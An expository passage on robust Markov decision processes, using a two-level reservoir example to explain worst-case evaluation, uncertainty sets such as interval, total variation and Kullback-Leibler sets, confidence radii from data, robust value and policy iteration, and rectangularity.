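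The same holds when nature picks probabilities instead of outcomes. *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (Wang, Gadot and colleagues, 2024) defines the worst probabilities separately for each policy. For one common type of uncertainty set, it proves that nature raises the probability of next states from which that policy does badly and lowers the probability of the others. Two policies that do badly from different states therefore face different worst probabilities.

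*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) gives an extreme example, in which the adversary falsifies the state that the decision maker observes. In a small problem described in the paper, a policy that acts at random isn't optimal under normal conditions, but the adversary cannot hurt it because the policy ignores the observed state.

### Why a sample understates the worst case

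It is tempting to simulate a policy many times, or replay it over past inflows, and report the highest cost that turns up. If the runs use inflow sequences $w^1, \dots, w^n$ from the outcome set and $C(\pi, w)$ is the total cost, then

$$\max_{i \le n} C(\pi, w^i) \;\le\; \max_{w} C(\pi, w).$$

The sampled figure can equal the true worst case but never exceed it, and extra runs can only raise it.

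The error differs between policies. Suppose an analyst simulates the two reservoir seasons ten times with the nominal probabilities. The chance that no run starts with a drought is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, and the average-case policy then appears to have zero cost. The robust policy's worst case is a first-season flood, which all ten runs miss only 3% of the time. If both policies are applied to the same ten sequences, there is therefore about a one in three chance that the average-case policy shows the lower worst cost, although its true worst cost is higher. Sampling favours policies that fail rarely but badly, which a worst-case analysis is supposed to identify.

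Longer horizons make the problem much worse. If the manager releases everything in each of ten seasons, nine droughts in a row lead to a cost of 27. Under the nominal probabilities, that happens once in a billion runs, so a million simulated runs have about one chance in a thousand of including it. The recursion computes this worst case in 90 evaluations. A planner who considers nine droughts in a row too unlikely to matter can rule them out explicitly and recompute the worst case. Relying on simulation also rules them out, but unintentionally, and with a cut-off that depends on the number of runs.

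A historical record is usually a much smaller sample than a simulation. Ten seasons of inflows have about an even chance of containing no two consecutive floods, so replaying the habit over every pair of neighbouring seasons would miss its worst case about half the time. A record is even harder to use where decisions affect the disturbance. In a fishery, for example, past catches determine the stock sizes at which people have observed growth, and a new harvest rule may lead to sizes nobody has observed. *Robust Data-Driven Dynamic Programming* describes a method that uses historical sample paths directly as the points at which it evaluates future costs. The method is asymptotically consistent, meaning that it approaches the right answer as the data grow without limit, but this does not guarantee accuracy with only ten seasons of records.

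A bad run proves that the cost can be at least that high. Proving that it can't be higher takes an argument that covers every outcome. One way is to find a function $\hat V$ that is at least the terminal cost at the end and satisfies

$$\hat V_k(x) \;\ge\; g(x,\pi_k(x),w) + \hat V_{k+1}\bigl(f(x,\pi_k(x),w)\bigr)$$

for every state, period and allowed disturbance. Applying the inequality along any sequence shows that the total cost never exceeds $\hat V_1(x)$. Iyengar proves a corresponding result for discounted rewards and shows that the tightest such bound equals the policy's worst-case value. Under the reservoir habit no season costs more than 3, so a bound of 3 per remaining season qualifies, which gives 6 for two seasons. An analyst who had seen a simulated cost of 2 would then know that the worst case lies between 2 and 6. The recursion closes the gap at 4.

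Sampling can still be useful if nature's choice is still found by optimisation. Li and colleagues consider problems with too many states to list, such as an inventory system whose demand may follow a low, normal or peak pattern. Their method draws samples from each pattern and uses them to improve nature's mix of the patterns step by step. With high probability, it estimates a policy's worst-case value to within $\epsilon$, plus the error from approximating the value function. The number of samples needed grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving $\epsilon$ takes about four times as many.

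### Adversaries that learn

When there are too many states to list in a table, researchers often train an adversary by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error. Much of this work concerns simulated robots, and the adversary usually distorts the robot's observations by a limited amount instead of choosing a physical disturbance. The evaluation problem still has the same structure, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) use in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. A fixed policy and its environment together form an MDP for the adversary, and the optimal policy in that MDP is the most damaging adversary.

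A trained adversary finds the exact worst case only if its training succeeds completely. Otherwise, the damage it causes is only a lower bound on the possible damage, as with any sampled run, though the run is chosen more carefully. Zhang and colleagues compared their adversary with an earlier attack that researchers had considered strong. The earlier attack made simulated walking robots stop moving, which left them with a positive reward less than a tenth of the normal one. The new adversary made them run in the wrong direction and collect a large negative reward. Anyone relying on the earlier attack would have concluded that the reward couldn't fall below zero.

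Heuristics for choosing the adversary's attack can fail even in tiny problems. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) constructs a case with three actions in which the adversary can shift a little probability between them, and a natural heuristic is to shift it towards the worst action. Suppose the actions have rewards of 10, 5 and 0 and the adversary can move a probability of 0.1. Moving it from the best action to the worst lowers the expected reward by 1.0, while moving it from the middle action to the worst lowers it by only 0.5. The heuristic allows either, so an adversary that follows it may do only half the possible damage.

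Training also depends on technical settings, such as how quickly the adversary changes its behaviour. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, found that the settings that produce the strongest adversary against one policy are often ineffective against another. A small set of adversaries tuned on one policy can therefore make another look robust only because they are weak against it. They tested each policy against 2,328 trained adversaries, while earlier work typically used 30 to 200. The most damaging of the 2,328 still gives only a lower bound on the worst-case damage, but a far more credible one.

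*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that training an adversary takes extra samples and computation that some applications can't spare, and proposes building the worst case into the evaluation recursion instead. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) cautions that a policy's worst-case value may be intractable to estimate even with a perfect simulator, so its experiments use a problem in which the worst-case probabilities have a simple formula. Ordinary simulation under those probabilities then gives the worst-case expected value as accurately as desired.

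### The guarantee covers only the stated set

An exact calculation can still mislead if the outcome set is wrong. Suppose an inflow of 3 units is possible in either season, but the manager left it off the list. The worst cost is then 6 for the robust policy, not 2, while it is 5 for the average-case policy and 8 for the habit. The average-case policy therefore has a better guarantee than the robust policy computed for the shorter list. Xu and Mannor point out more generally that the appeal of a robust solution depends heavily on the precise outcome set, which planners often choose ad hoc.

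More data can help with only part of this problem. Li and colleagues distinguish between errors from having few observations and errors from a change in the system. A planner can shrink the set as observations accumulate if future demand follows the same process as past demand. But when a promotion, a new season or a supplier's failure changes that process, the number of past observations doesn't determine how large the set should be. Similarly, if a new dam upstream changed the river, a manager with a century of inflow records would have to use knowledge of the dam to decide which inflows to add to the list.

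## When nature picks the probabilities instead of the outcome

An outcome set doesn't include the frequencies in the manager's records. A *robust Markov decision process* uses them to estimate probabilities but allows for error in the estimate. Nature chooses a probability distribution from an uncertainty set around the estimate, and the outcome is then drawn at random from that distribution.

### The model and its recursion

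For every state $x$ and decision $u$, the planner specifies an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}(x,u)$ of distributions over the outcomes. In each period the manager observes the state and decides, and nature then replies with a distribution from the set. The lowest expected total cost that the manager can guarantee satisfies

$$V_k(x) = \min_{u \in U(x)}\; \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(x,u)}\; \sum_{w} p(w)\,\bigl[\, g(x,u,w) + V_{k+1}\bigl(f(x,u,w)\bigr) \bigr],$$

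where $V_{N+1}$ is the terminal cost. This is the recursion of Iyengar and of Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. Nilim and El Ghaoui count costs, as here, while Iyengar counts rewards. Both define the distributions over next states. The reservoir needs distributions over inflows, because after a release of one unit from a full reservoir, inflows of 1 and 2 lead to the same level but only the larger one causes a spill.

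The earlier induction proof still works when nature picks a distribution instead of a single disturbance, provided the sets it picks from are rectangular, meaning that its choice in one state or period never restricts its other choices. Iyengar proves that, under this condition, the manager doesn't need to randomise or remember past states.

The order of moves also stops mattering, because nature chooses a distribution separately for each possible release. Even if the manager knew these choices in advance, the guaranteed cost would stay the same. Nilim and El Ghaoui call this perfect duality. With a perfect forecast, by contrast, nature had to commit to one inflow for all releases, and the manager gained by seeing it.

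### Nature's one-period problem

The extra computation comes from the inner problem. For a fixed state and decision, let $c_w$ be the cost in the square brackets above when the outcome is $w$, and let $m$ be the number of outcomes. Nature chooses a distribution $p$ from the set to maximise $\sum_w p(w)\,c_w$. An ordinary average takes about $m$ operations, which is the baseline for measuring how much computation the maximum adds.

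If the set is a list of $K$ distributions, such as one from each of several climate models, solving the inner problem only requires computing $K$ averages. If the set consists of all distributions that satisfy some linear inequalities, the inner problem is a linear program. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs*, state that a general solver takes about $m^{3.5}$ operations, multiplied by the number of bits in the data. The planner has to solve one such problem for every state, decision and period, so choosing a set with a faster solution saves computing time.

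The full reservoir with two seasons left shows how the faster methods work. As before, a season without a release costs 3, each spilled unit costs 2, and inflows of 0, 1 and 2 have nominal probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Releasing nothing in the first season costs a total of 3, 5 or 7, depending on the inflow, with an average of 5.4. A sensible manager would release water, but the recursion has to evaluate this action too, and nature's choices are easy to follow because the three costs differ.

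### Interval bounds

The simplest set gives each probability a lower and an upper bound. Suppose the drought probability lies between 0.05 and 0.2, the probability of an inflow of 1 between 0.4 and 0.75, and the flood probability between 0.15 and 0.45. Nature proceeds as follows:

1. It gives each outcome its lower bound, which uses up 0.6 of the total probability.
2. It sorts the outcomes by cost.
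3. It adds the remaining 0.4 to the costliest outcome until that outcome reaches its upper bound, then to the next costliest, and so on.

Nature adds 0.3 to the flood's probability, bringing it to 0.45, and the last 0.1 to that of the inflow of 1, bringing it to 0.5. The drought stays at 0.05. The expected cost is $0.05\cdot 3 + 0.5\cdot 5 + 0.45\cdot 7 = 5.8$. Nature could raise it only by moving probability from a lower-cost outcome above its lower bound to a higher-cost outcome below its upper bound, and no such pair remains.

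The algorithm takes about $m \log m$ operations, most of them for sorting. Asadi and colleagues describe a version for sets in which no probability may differ from its nominal value by more than some $\delta$. It starts at the nominal distribution and moves probability from the outcomes that are best for the controller to those that are worst, and it takes the same number of operations.

Researchers disagree about whether such sets are useful. Iyengar advises against them because they have no basis in statistical theory, which makes setting their size "nearly impossible". Asadi and colleagues, by contrast, say that bounds on each probability arise naturally from samples. They have a point, since a statistician can compute a confidence interval for each probability separately. The stronger objection, from Nilim and El Ghaoui, is that intervals can lead to very conservative policies. With 100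 equally likely outcomes and a tolerance of 0.01 for each, nature can move half of the total probability by eliminating the 50 best outcomes and doubling the probability of the other 50.

### Total variation

A total variation set limits the amount of probability that nature can move. The total variation distance between $p$ and the nominal distribution $q$ is

$$d_{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac12 \sum_w |p(w)-q(w)|.$$

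The total variation distance is half the $L_1$ distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences. Overlooking this conversion doubles or halves the radius. Zhong and Ye (2026) state the same conversion in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

With a radius of $d$, nature adds $d$ to the probability of the highest-cost outcome, capping it at 1. It subtracts the same total from the other outcomes, starting with the lowest-cost one and moving to the next whenever a probability reaches 0. In the example with $d = 0.2$, the flood probability rises to 0.5. The drought has a probability of only 0.1, so the other 0.1 comes from the inflow of 1. The new probabilities are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and the expected cost is 6.0. The work is again about $m\log m$ because the outcomes must be sorted.

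If the lowest-cost outcome has a probability of at least $d$, the calculation is simpler, because the expected cost rises by exactly $d$ times the difference between the highest and lowest cost. Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use formulas of this kind for a whole family of distances. They allow negative probabilities, so they never have to check whether an outcome has run out of probability. For the example, the formula gives $5.4 + 0.2 \cdot 4 = 6.2$ instead of 6.0, because it gives the drought a probability of $-0.1$. They accept that their sets may include absurd models and make policies too cautious, but a robust update takes only about as long as an ordinary one. In their experiments, their method was two orders of magnitude faster than earlier robust methods for training policies by gradient steps.

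Total variation treats all moves of probability alike, whether from an inflow of 1 to an inflow of 2 or from a drought to a flood. A Wasserstein set, which Zhong and Ye also cover, instead limits the amount moved multiplied by the distance it moves. This suits quantities such as inflows, where estimation errors are more likely to shift probability between neighbouring values than between distant ones.

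### Kullback-Leibler divergence

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, measures how far $p$ is from $q$ by

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_w p(w) \ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}.$$

The divergence $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is zero if $p$ and $q$ are equal and positive otherwise. Nature maximises the expected cost over all $p$ with $D(p\,\|\,q) \le t$. This problem has $m$ unknowns, but it reduces to a search over a single number.

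Attach a multiplier $\lambda > 0$ to the limit on the divergence. For a fixed $\lambda$, nature maximises

$$\sum_w p(w)\,c_w + \lambda\,\bigl(t - D(p\,\|\,q)\bigr).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each $p(w)$ to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1, gives $p(w)$ proportional to $q(w)\,e^{c_w/\lambda}$. Nature therefore multiplies each nominal probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the cost, and rescales. Substituting this distribution back leaves an expression in $\lambda$ alone, and the worst expected cost is its minimum:

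$$\max_{p:\,D(p\|q)\le t}\; \sum_w p(w)\,c_w \;=\; \min_{\lambda > 0}\; \Bigl[\lambda t + \lambda \ln \sum_w q(w)\,e^{c_w/\lambda}\Bigr].$$

The expression on the right is convex in $\lambda$, so the planner can find the minimum by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Iyengar shows that the starting interval runs from 0 to $1/t$ once the costs are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each step takes about $m$ operations. Nilim and El Ghaoui give a total of about $m \log(v_{\max}/\delta)$ operations for an answer accurate to within $\delta$, where $v_{\max}$ is an upper bound on the value function.

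Suppose the manager of the full reservoir releases both units. The total cost is then 3 in a drought and 0 for any other inflow. For $t = 0.03$, the best $\lambda$ is about 4.4, so nature multiplies the weight of a drought by $e^{3/4.4}$, or about 2. After rescaling, the drought probability rises from 0.1 to 0.18, and the expected cost rises from 0.3 to 0.54. When $t$ is at least $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, nature can make the drought certain.

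An outcome with a nominal probability of zero keeps that probability however large $t$ is, since any positive value would make the divergence infinite. A manager whose records contain no drought therefore gets no protection against drought. Nilim and El Ghaoui also consider the divergence with its arguments reversed, $D(q\,\|\,p) \le t$. If $q$ holds the observed frequencies, this set contains every distribution $p$ that makes the record sufficiently likely. These distributions can give positive probability to outcomes absent from the record, and bisection still solves the inner problem.

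Iyengar also replaces the divergence with the sum of $(p(w)-q(w))^2/q(w)$. Sorting then gives an exact answer in about $m \log m$ operations. If nature doesn't reduce any probability to zero, the worst expected cost is the mean plus $\sqrt t$ times the standard deviation of the costs.

| Uncertainty set | Nature's method | Work for $m$ outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| List of $K$ distributions | Compute each average | $Km$ |
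| Interval bounds | Sort, then fill up the costliest outcomes | $m\log m$ |
| Total variation | Sort, then move probability to the costliest outcome | $m\log m$ |
| Kullback-Leibler | Search for the best $\lambda$ | $m\log(v_{\max}/\delta)$ |
| General linear constraints | Solve a linear program | about $m^{3.5}$ times the number of bits |

### From the average-case to the robust release

In the two-season reservoir, the uncertainty affects only one decision, which is whether to release two units or one from a full reservoir in the first season. As before, releasing two costs 3 in a drought and releasing one costs 2 in a flood. With a total variation radius of $d$, nature raises the probability of the harmful inflow by $d$, so the worst expected costs are

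$$3\,(0.1 + d) \quad\text{and}\quad 2\,(0.3 + d),$$

until the probability in brackets reaches 1.

| Radius $d$ | Release 2 | Release 1 | Robust release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | either |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 0.9 or more | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1 |

A radius of 0 gives the average-case policy and its mean cost of 0.3. A radius of 0.9 or more gives the same costs as the recursion over outcomes, 3 and 2. The choice switches at $d = 0.3$, so a manager who trusts the estimates to within 0.3 should empty the reservoir, even though that is the wrong choice against the worst outcome. With a Wasserstein set that measures distance in units of inflow, the choice also switches at 0.3, because an inflow of 1 is next to both extremes and has enough probability to shift to them.

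With the Kullback-Leibler set, the manager keeps releasing two units for much longer, until $t \approx 0.69$, when nature can raise the drought probability to 0.57 or the flood probability to 0.86. The two sets respond to different features of the costs. Under total variation, the extra cost is proportional to the range, which is 3 for releasing two units and 2 for releasing one, so a larger radius soon counts against releasing two. Under a small Kullback-Leibler radius, the extra cost is roughly proportional to the standard deviation, which is 0.90 for releasing two and 0.92 for releasing one, so enlarging the set hardly changes the gap between them. The choice of set therefore affects how heavily a rare, expensive outcome counts, even when the planner picks the set because its inner problem is easy to solve.

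### Setting the radius from data

The planner can choose the radius so that the set contains the true distribution with a stated probability, such as 95%. For total variation, finding that radius takes one standard inequality and some counting.

Let $\hat p$ be the observed frequencies in $n$ independent years and $p$ the true distribution. Their total variation distance is the largest amount by which the frequency of any group of outcomes exceeds its true probability. For a single group, such as "drought or flood", Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an excess of $d$ or more to $e^{-2nd^2}$. With $m$ outcomes there are $2^m$ groups, but the empty group and the group of all outcomes never show an error. Adding up the chances for the others gives

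$$\Pr\bigl(d_{TV}(\hat p, p) \ge d\bigr) \;\le\; (2^m - 2)\,e^{-2nd^2}.$$

In terms of the $L_1$ error $\varepsilon = 2d$, the right-hand side is $(2^m-2)\,e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$. The reservoir has three outcomes, so the factor in front is 6. Setting the bound equal to 0.05 gives

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 120}{2n}} \approx \frac{1.55}{\sqrt n}.$$

A hundred years of records give $d \approx 0.155$. The manager then releases two units, with a guaranteed expected cost of $3 \cdot 0.255$, or about 0.76. If the frequencies were the same but the record covered 26 years or fewer, $d$ would exceed 0.3 and the robust release would be one unit. Halving $d$ takes four times as many years of records.

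Dividing inflows into finer classes increases the radius. With 100 classes instead of three, a century of records gives $d \approx 0.60$, and nature can move more than half the probability to the most harmful class. A planner with a short record may therefore get a more useful guarantee from a few broad classes, even though they describe the river less accurately.

For the Kullback-Leibler set, Iyengar uses the fact that $2n\,D(p\,\|\,\hat p)$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom when $n$ is large. For three outcomes and 95% confidence, this gives $t \approx 3.0/n$. With a century of records, $t$ is about 0.03, as in the earlier example, and the guaranteed expected cost of releasing two units is 0.54, compared with 0.76 for total variation.

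The two methods can lead to different releases from the same data. With 20 years of records, the total variation set leads to releasing one unit and the Kullback-Leibler set to releasing two, although both aim at 95% confidence. The Kullback-Leibler set would lead to releasing one unit only if the record covered four years or fewer. The total variation bound holds for any number of years, but it is loose because it adds up the chances of error for overlapping groups. The chi-square result is tighter but only approximate, and with a drought frequency of one in ten, the manager has seen only about two droughts in 20 years. With so short a record, a cautious manager has reason to prefer the looser bound.

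With the same $t$, the set based on squared differences lies inside the Kullback-Leibler set, so nature has fewer options and the guarantee is weaker. Iyengar uses the same $t$ but describes the result as a conservative approximation. For three outcomes and a long record, the smaller set has only about a 78% chance of containing the true distribution, instead of 95%. Doubling $t$ restores the intended confidence.

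Planners may also know something the records don't show, and Nilim and El Ghaoui let them add this prior information to the observed frequencies. This works much like adding imaginary years to the record, and it could give drought a positive nominal probability before one has occurred. Robust planning may still help if the planner can only guess the radius. In a path-planning example, Nilim and El Ghaoui found that a crude guess improved the worst-case expected travel time considerably.

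### What the 95% means

If the true distribution lies in the set, the robust policy's true expected cost cannot exceed the computed worst-case value. So whatever confidence the set has, the bound on the cost has at least the same confidence. Grand-Clément states this for rewards:

$$\Pr\bigl(\text{true expected reward} \ge \text{computed worst-case value}\bigr) \;\ge\; \Pr\bigl(\text{true distribution} \in \text{set}\bigr).$$

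The probability reflects the randomness of the record. Among many managers who each collected 100 independent years of data and applied the method, at least 95% would have a valid bound. The left side can be larger than the right because the bound may hold even when the true distribution lies outside the set. For example, if the record overstates both droughts and floods, the true distribution may lie outside the set while the true cost is well below the bound.

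As with any set of distributions, the bound covers only the expected cost. It also depends on several assumptions about the record:

- The years must be independent. If dry years tend to follow one another, a century of records contains less information than 100 separate draws, and the formula makes the radius too small.
- The future must follow the same distribution as the past, and the list of outcomes must be complete.
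- The planner must fix the confidence level in advance. Trying several radii and keeping the one with the most convenient policy makes the stated confidence meaningless.

If the distribution depends on the state and the decision, as in a fishery, the sets for all combinations of the two must contain their true distributions at the same time. With 1,000 combinations and 100 observations of each, the planner can allow each set an error chance of 0.05/1,000. For three outcomes, this raises the radius from 0.155 to 0.242, which is a much smaller obstacle than collecting the 100,000 observations.

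The statistics also assume one fixed distribution, whereas nature in the recursion may pick a different member of the set each period. Nilim and El Ghaoui accept this mismatch because the problem with fixed probabilities seems hard to solve. The guarantee remains valid, since nature could pick the same distribution every period, but it may be more pessimistic than necessary.

### Endless horizons and value iteration

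A reservoir has no obvious last season. With an infinite horizon and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the guaranteed cost no longer depends on the period, and the recursion becomes an equation with $V$ on both sides:

$$V(x) = \min_{u}\; \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(x,u)}\; \sum_w p(w)\,\bigl[\,g(x,u,w) + \gamma\,V\bigl(f(x,u,w)\bigr)\bigr].$$

Write $TV$ for the function that the right-hand side produces from any guess $V$. Suppose two guesses $V$ and $V'$ differ by at most $\epsilon$ in every state. For any decision and any distribution, the expected discounted later costs then differ by at most $\gamma\epsilon$. Taking the largest of several numbers, or the smallest, cannot widen the gap, so $TV$ and $TV'$ also differ by at most $\gamma\epsilon$:

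$$\max_x |TV(x) - TV'(x)| \;\le\; \gamma\, \max_x |V(x) - V'(x)|.$$

A map with this property is a *contraction*, so the equation $V = TV$ has exactly one solution, $V^*$. *Robust value iteration* finds it by repeated passes from any starting guess, as in the evaluation of a fixed policy, and after $k$ passes the error is at most $\gamma^k$ times the initial error. At $\gamma = 0.9$, reducing the error by a factor of 1,000 takes 66 passes, because $0.9^{66}$ is just below 0.001. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it takes 688. Ordinary value iteration takes the same number of passes, since nature's maximum doesn't affect the rate.

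For the reservoir with $\gamma = 0.9$, a total variation radius of 0.1 and starting values of zero, the first pass gives values of 3, 0 and 0 for the three levels. The second gives 3.54, 0.54 and 0.54, and the values converge to 8.4, 5.4 and 5.4. The error after the first pass is 5.4 at every level, and each later pass reduces it by exactly a tenth, so the contraction bound can be tight even in a tiny problem.

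The planner can tell when to stop without knowing $V^*$. Grand-Clément shows that if a pass changes no value by more than $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$, the values before that pass were already within $\epsilon$ of $V^*$. The policy that is best for those values can fall short of the best guarantee by up to $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this bound is $18\epsilon$, so a planner who wants a policy within 0.1 of the best guarantee should compute the values to within about 0.006.

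Errors in the inner problem also accumulate. With a Kullback-Leibler set, bisection gives only an approximate maximum, and Nilim and El Ghaoui require it to be accurate to within $(1-\gamma)\epsilon/2\gamma$. Reaching this accuracy takes few steps because each halving of the interval doubles the accuracy. Robustness multiplies the total work by a factor that grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$, so Nilim and El Ghaoui conclude that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost".

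In practice, the robust method is somewhat slower than that conclusion suggests. In Iyengar's runs on random problems with 500 states, the robust and ordinary methods needed almost the same number of passes, about 150, but each robust pass took nearly twice as long. With 2,000 states, the robust method took almost five times as long overall. Iyengar notes that the code was not optimised, and a fivefold slowdown is still small compared with that from solving a general linear program for every inner problem.

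Discounting also weakens the case for saving water, even when nature is hostile. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the radius at which the manager switches from releasing two units to releasing one rises from 0.3 to 0.47. A spill costs 2 immediately, but a shortage comes a season later, so its cost is discounted from 3 to 2.7.

### Robust policy iteration

Value iteration keeps refining its value estimates long after the policy has stopped changing. *Robust policy iteration* works with policies directly. Starting from any policy, it computes the policy's worst-case value exactly, then uses those values to choose the best decision in each state, assuming nature picks the worst allowed probabilities. It repeats both steps until no decision changes.

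For the reservoir with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a radius of 0.6, the method can start with the policy that always releases everything. Its worst-case expected costs from levels 0, 1 and 2 are 21.9, 18.9 and 18.9. At the full level, releasing one unit and then returning to the old policy would cost $0.9\cdot 18.9 + 2\cdot 0.9 = 18.81$, which is less than 18.9, so the method makes that change. The new policy's costs are 21.9, 18.9 and 18.43. No other change lowers any of them, so the method stops after two evaluations.

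Grand-Clément proves that each round reduces the error by at least the factor $\gamma$, a worst-case rate no better than value iteration's. Policy iteration usually needs far fewer rounds, and Iyengar's problems with 500 states took about three. But each round requires a lot of computation, because evaluating a policy means solving nature's dynamic program, and total running times in those tests were only moderately shorter than for value iteration. Iyengar observes that planners usually replace the exact evaluation with a few passes of value iteration.

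Ordinary Markov decision processes can also be solved exactly with a single linear program. Iyengar found that the natural robust version of this program isn't convex, so standard solvers cannot handle it. In 2026, Zhong and Ye got around this for sets described by linear constraints by writing a fixed number of policy iteration steps as constraints of a single linear program. Its solution gives the exact robust values and all optimal stationary policies. For a fixed discount factor, the size of the program grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

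Until recently, it was also unclear how fast robust policy iteration is guaranteed to be. The strongest kind of guarantee is a *strongly polynomial* bound, which limits the number of arithmetic operations by a polynomial in the number of states and decisions, no matter how many digits the probabilities have. Ordinary policy iteration has had such a bound for fixed discount factors since 2011. Asadi and colleagues proved a strongly polynomial bound for the robust version when nature's set limits the error in each probability by a common $\delta$. Their proof does not treat each corner of the set as one of finitely many moves. That would turn the problem into a game with a known bound, but they point out that a set of interval bounds can have exponentially many corners.

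Zhong and Ye improved that bound and extended the result to general intervals, weighted $L_1$ distances and Wasserstein sets. With $S$ states and $A$ combinations of state and decision, their bound on the total work is proportional to

$$(A - S + 1)\,\bigl[(1+G)\,(S^3 + C_{\text{in}}) + C_{\text{out}}\bigr].$$

$C_{\text{in}}$ is the computation needed to solve the inner problem for one decision in each state, $C_{\text{out}}$ is the computation needed to solve it for all combinations, and $G$ controls how many steps it takes to evaluate a policy. The reservoir has six combinations and three levels, so the factor in front is 4.

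These results don't cover Kullback-Leibler sets, which have curved boundaries that no finite list of linear constraints can describe. They also require a fixed discount factor. If the discount factor is part of the input and may be arbitrarily close to 1, an exact linear program that can be built in polynomial time would also give a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games, a class of games on graphs. Zhong and Ye describe the existence of such an algorithm as a longstanding open problem.

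## When the recursion gives the right answer and when it fails

The robust recursion lets nature pick the worst distribution separately in every state and period, but real uncertainty often allows less freedom. A river's inflow to a reservoir has the same distribution whether the reservoir is full or empty, and a fish stock's growth rate may be unknown but constant from year to year. When nature's choices are linked in these ways, the recursion can solve a harsher problem than the one the manager faces.

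### Two forms of rectangularity

A *model* here is a complete list of probability distributions, one for every combination of state and decision. Nature picks a model from a set $\mathcal{P}$. The set is *rectangular by state and decision*, or sa-rectangular, if nature can choose each distribution on the list without restricting any other:

$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{x,u} \mathcal{P}(x,u).$$

Iyengar, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, assumed this form. A set is *rectangular by state*, or s-rectangular, if nature's choices in different states are independent, but its distributions for different decisions in the same state may depend on each other:

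$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{x} \mathcal{P}(x).$$

Each member of $\mathcal{P}(x)$ is a list of distributions, one for every decision in state $x$. The name "rectangularity" comes from the fact that a point's horizontal position in a rectangle doesn't limit its vertical position, as it would in a disc.

*On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a shop that orders stock every day. Under rectangularity by state and decision, nature can choose weak demand for a large order and strong demand for a small one. Under rectangularity by state, demand may depend on the stock in the shop but not on the size of the order, which is usually more realistic. Similarly, rainfall doesn't depend on how much water the reservoir manager releases.

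This restriction on nature can make it worthwhile to randomise. Suppose the reservoir is full with two seasons left, where releasing two units costs 3 in a drought and releasing one costs 2 in a flood. The nominal probabilities for inflows of 0, 1 and 2 are again 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and nature may move 0.3 of the probability between inflows. If nature can choose a different distribution for each release, both releases have a worst-case expected cost of 1.2, and so does any mixture of them.

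Now suppose nature has to choose one inflow distribution $p$ for both releases. A manager who releases two units with probability $q$, and one unit otherwise, has an expected cost of

$$3q\,p(0) + 2(1-q)\,p(2).$$

Nature adds its 0.3 to the drought or the flood, whichever has the larger coefficient. At $q = 2/5$ both coefficients are 1.2, and the worst expected cost is $0.48 + 0.3 \cdot 1.2 = 0.84$. Any other $q$ gives a higher worst expected cost. A manager who doesn't randomise still has a worst expected cost of 1.2, because only the distribution for the chosen release then matters. As in the game with simultaneous moves, the 0.84 is an average over the manager's own random choice of release.

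Iyengar's result that the manager need not randomise therefore doesn't extend to sets that are only rectangular by state. Grand-Clément proves that if nature's set in a state has dimension $k$, the manager never has to mix more than $k+1$ decisions. The probabilities can be irrational even in tiny problems. In an example with two states, two actions and a discount factor of 1/2, the best policy takes one action with probability $\sqrt3 - 1$, or about 0.73.

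### Where the proof uses rectangularity

The induction proof of the recursion has two halves, and only one needs rectangularity. Let $\mathcal{P}(x,u)$ contain every distribution that some model in $\mathcal{P}$ assigns to state $x$ and decision $u$, and suppose the manager runs the recursion on these sets, with outcomes measured as costs.

The manager can guarantee the resulting cost whether or not $\mathcal{P}$ is rectangular, because the recursion uses the worst distribution in $\mathcal{P}(x,u)$ for each state and decision. Whatever model nature picks, its distribution for the current state and decision belongs to that set.

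The other half of the proof shows that nature can force this cost. To do so, nature needs a single model made up of the distributions that attain the maximum at each state and decision. If $\mathcal{P}$ is a product, it contains that model. Otherwise it may not, and nature may be unable to force a cost as high as the recursion gives.

The recursion can therefore fail only by overestimating the guaranteed cost, and a different policy may achieve the lower true guarantee.

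If the set is only rectangular by state, the distributions that hurt the manager most depend on how the manager mixes decisions. Suppose nature must choose its model before the first period and keep it. To prevent the manager from doing better than the recursion's value, nature needs distributions that work against every mixture of decisions, including mixtures that the manager adopts later after learning something. The minimax theorem guarantees that such distributions exist if the set is *convex*, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Without convexity, they may not exist.

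### A hidden choice that the manager can learn

Grand-Clément gives an example of this failure, in which the manager collects rewards. From a starting state, the manager takes one of two actions. Action 1 leads to a good state with probability $p$ and to a bad state otherwise, and for action 2 the probabilities are reversed. The manager receives a reward of 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state, and both states lead straight back to the start. Nature chooses $p = 0$ or $p = 1$ once, before play begins, so one action always leads to the good state and the other never does.

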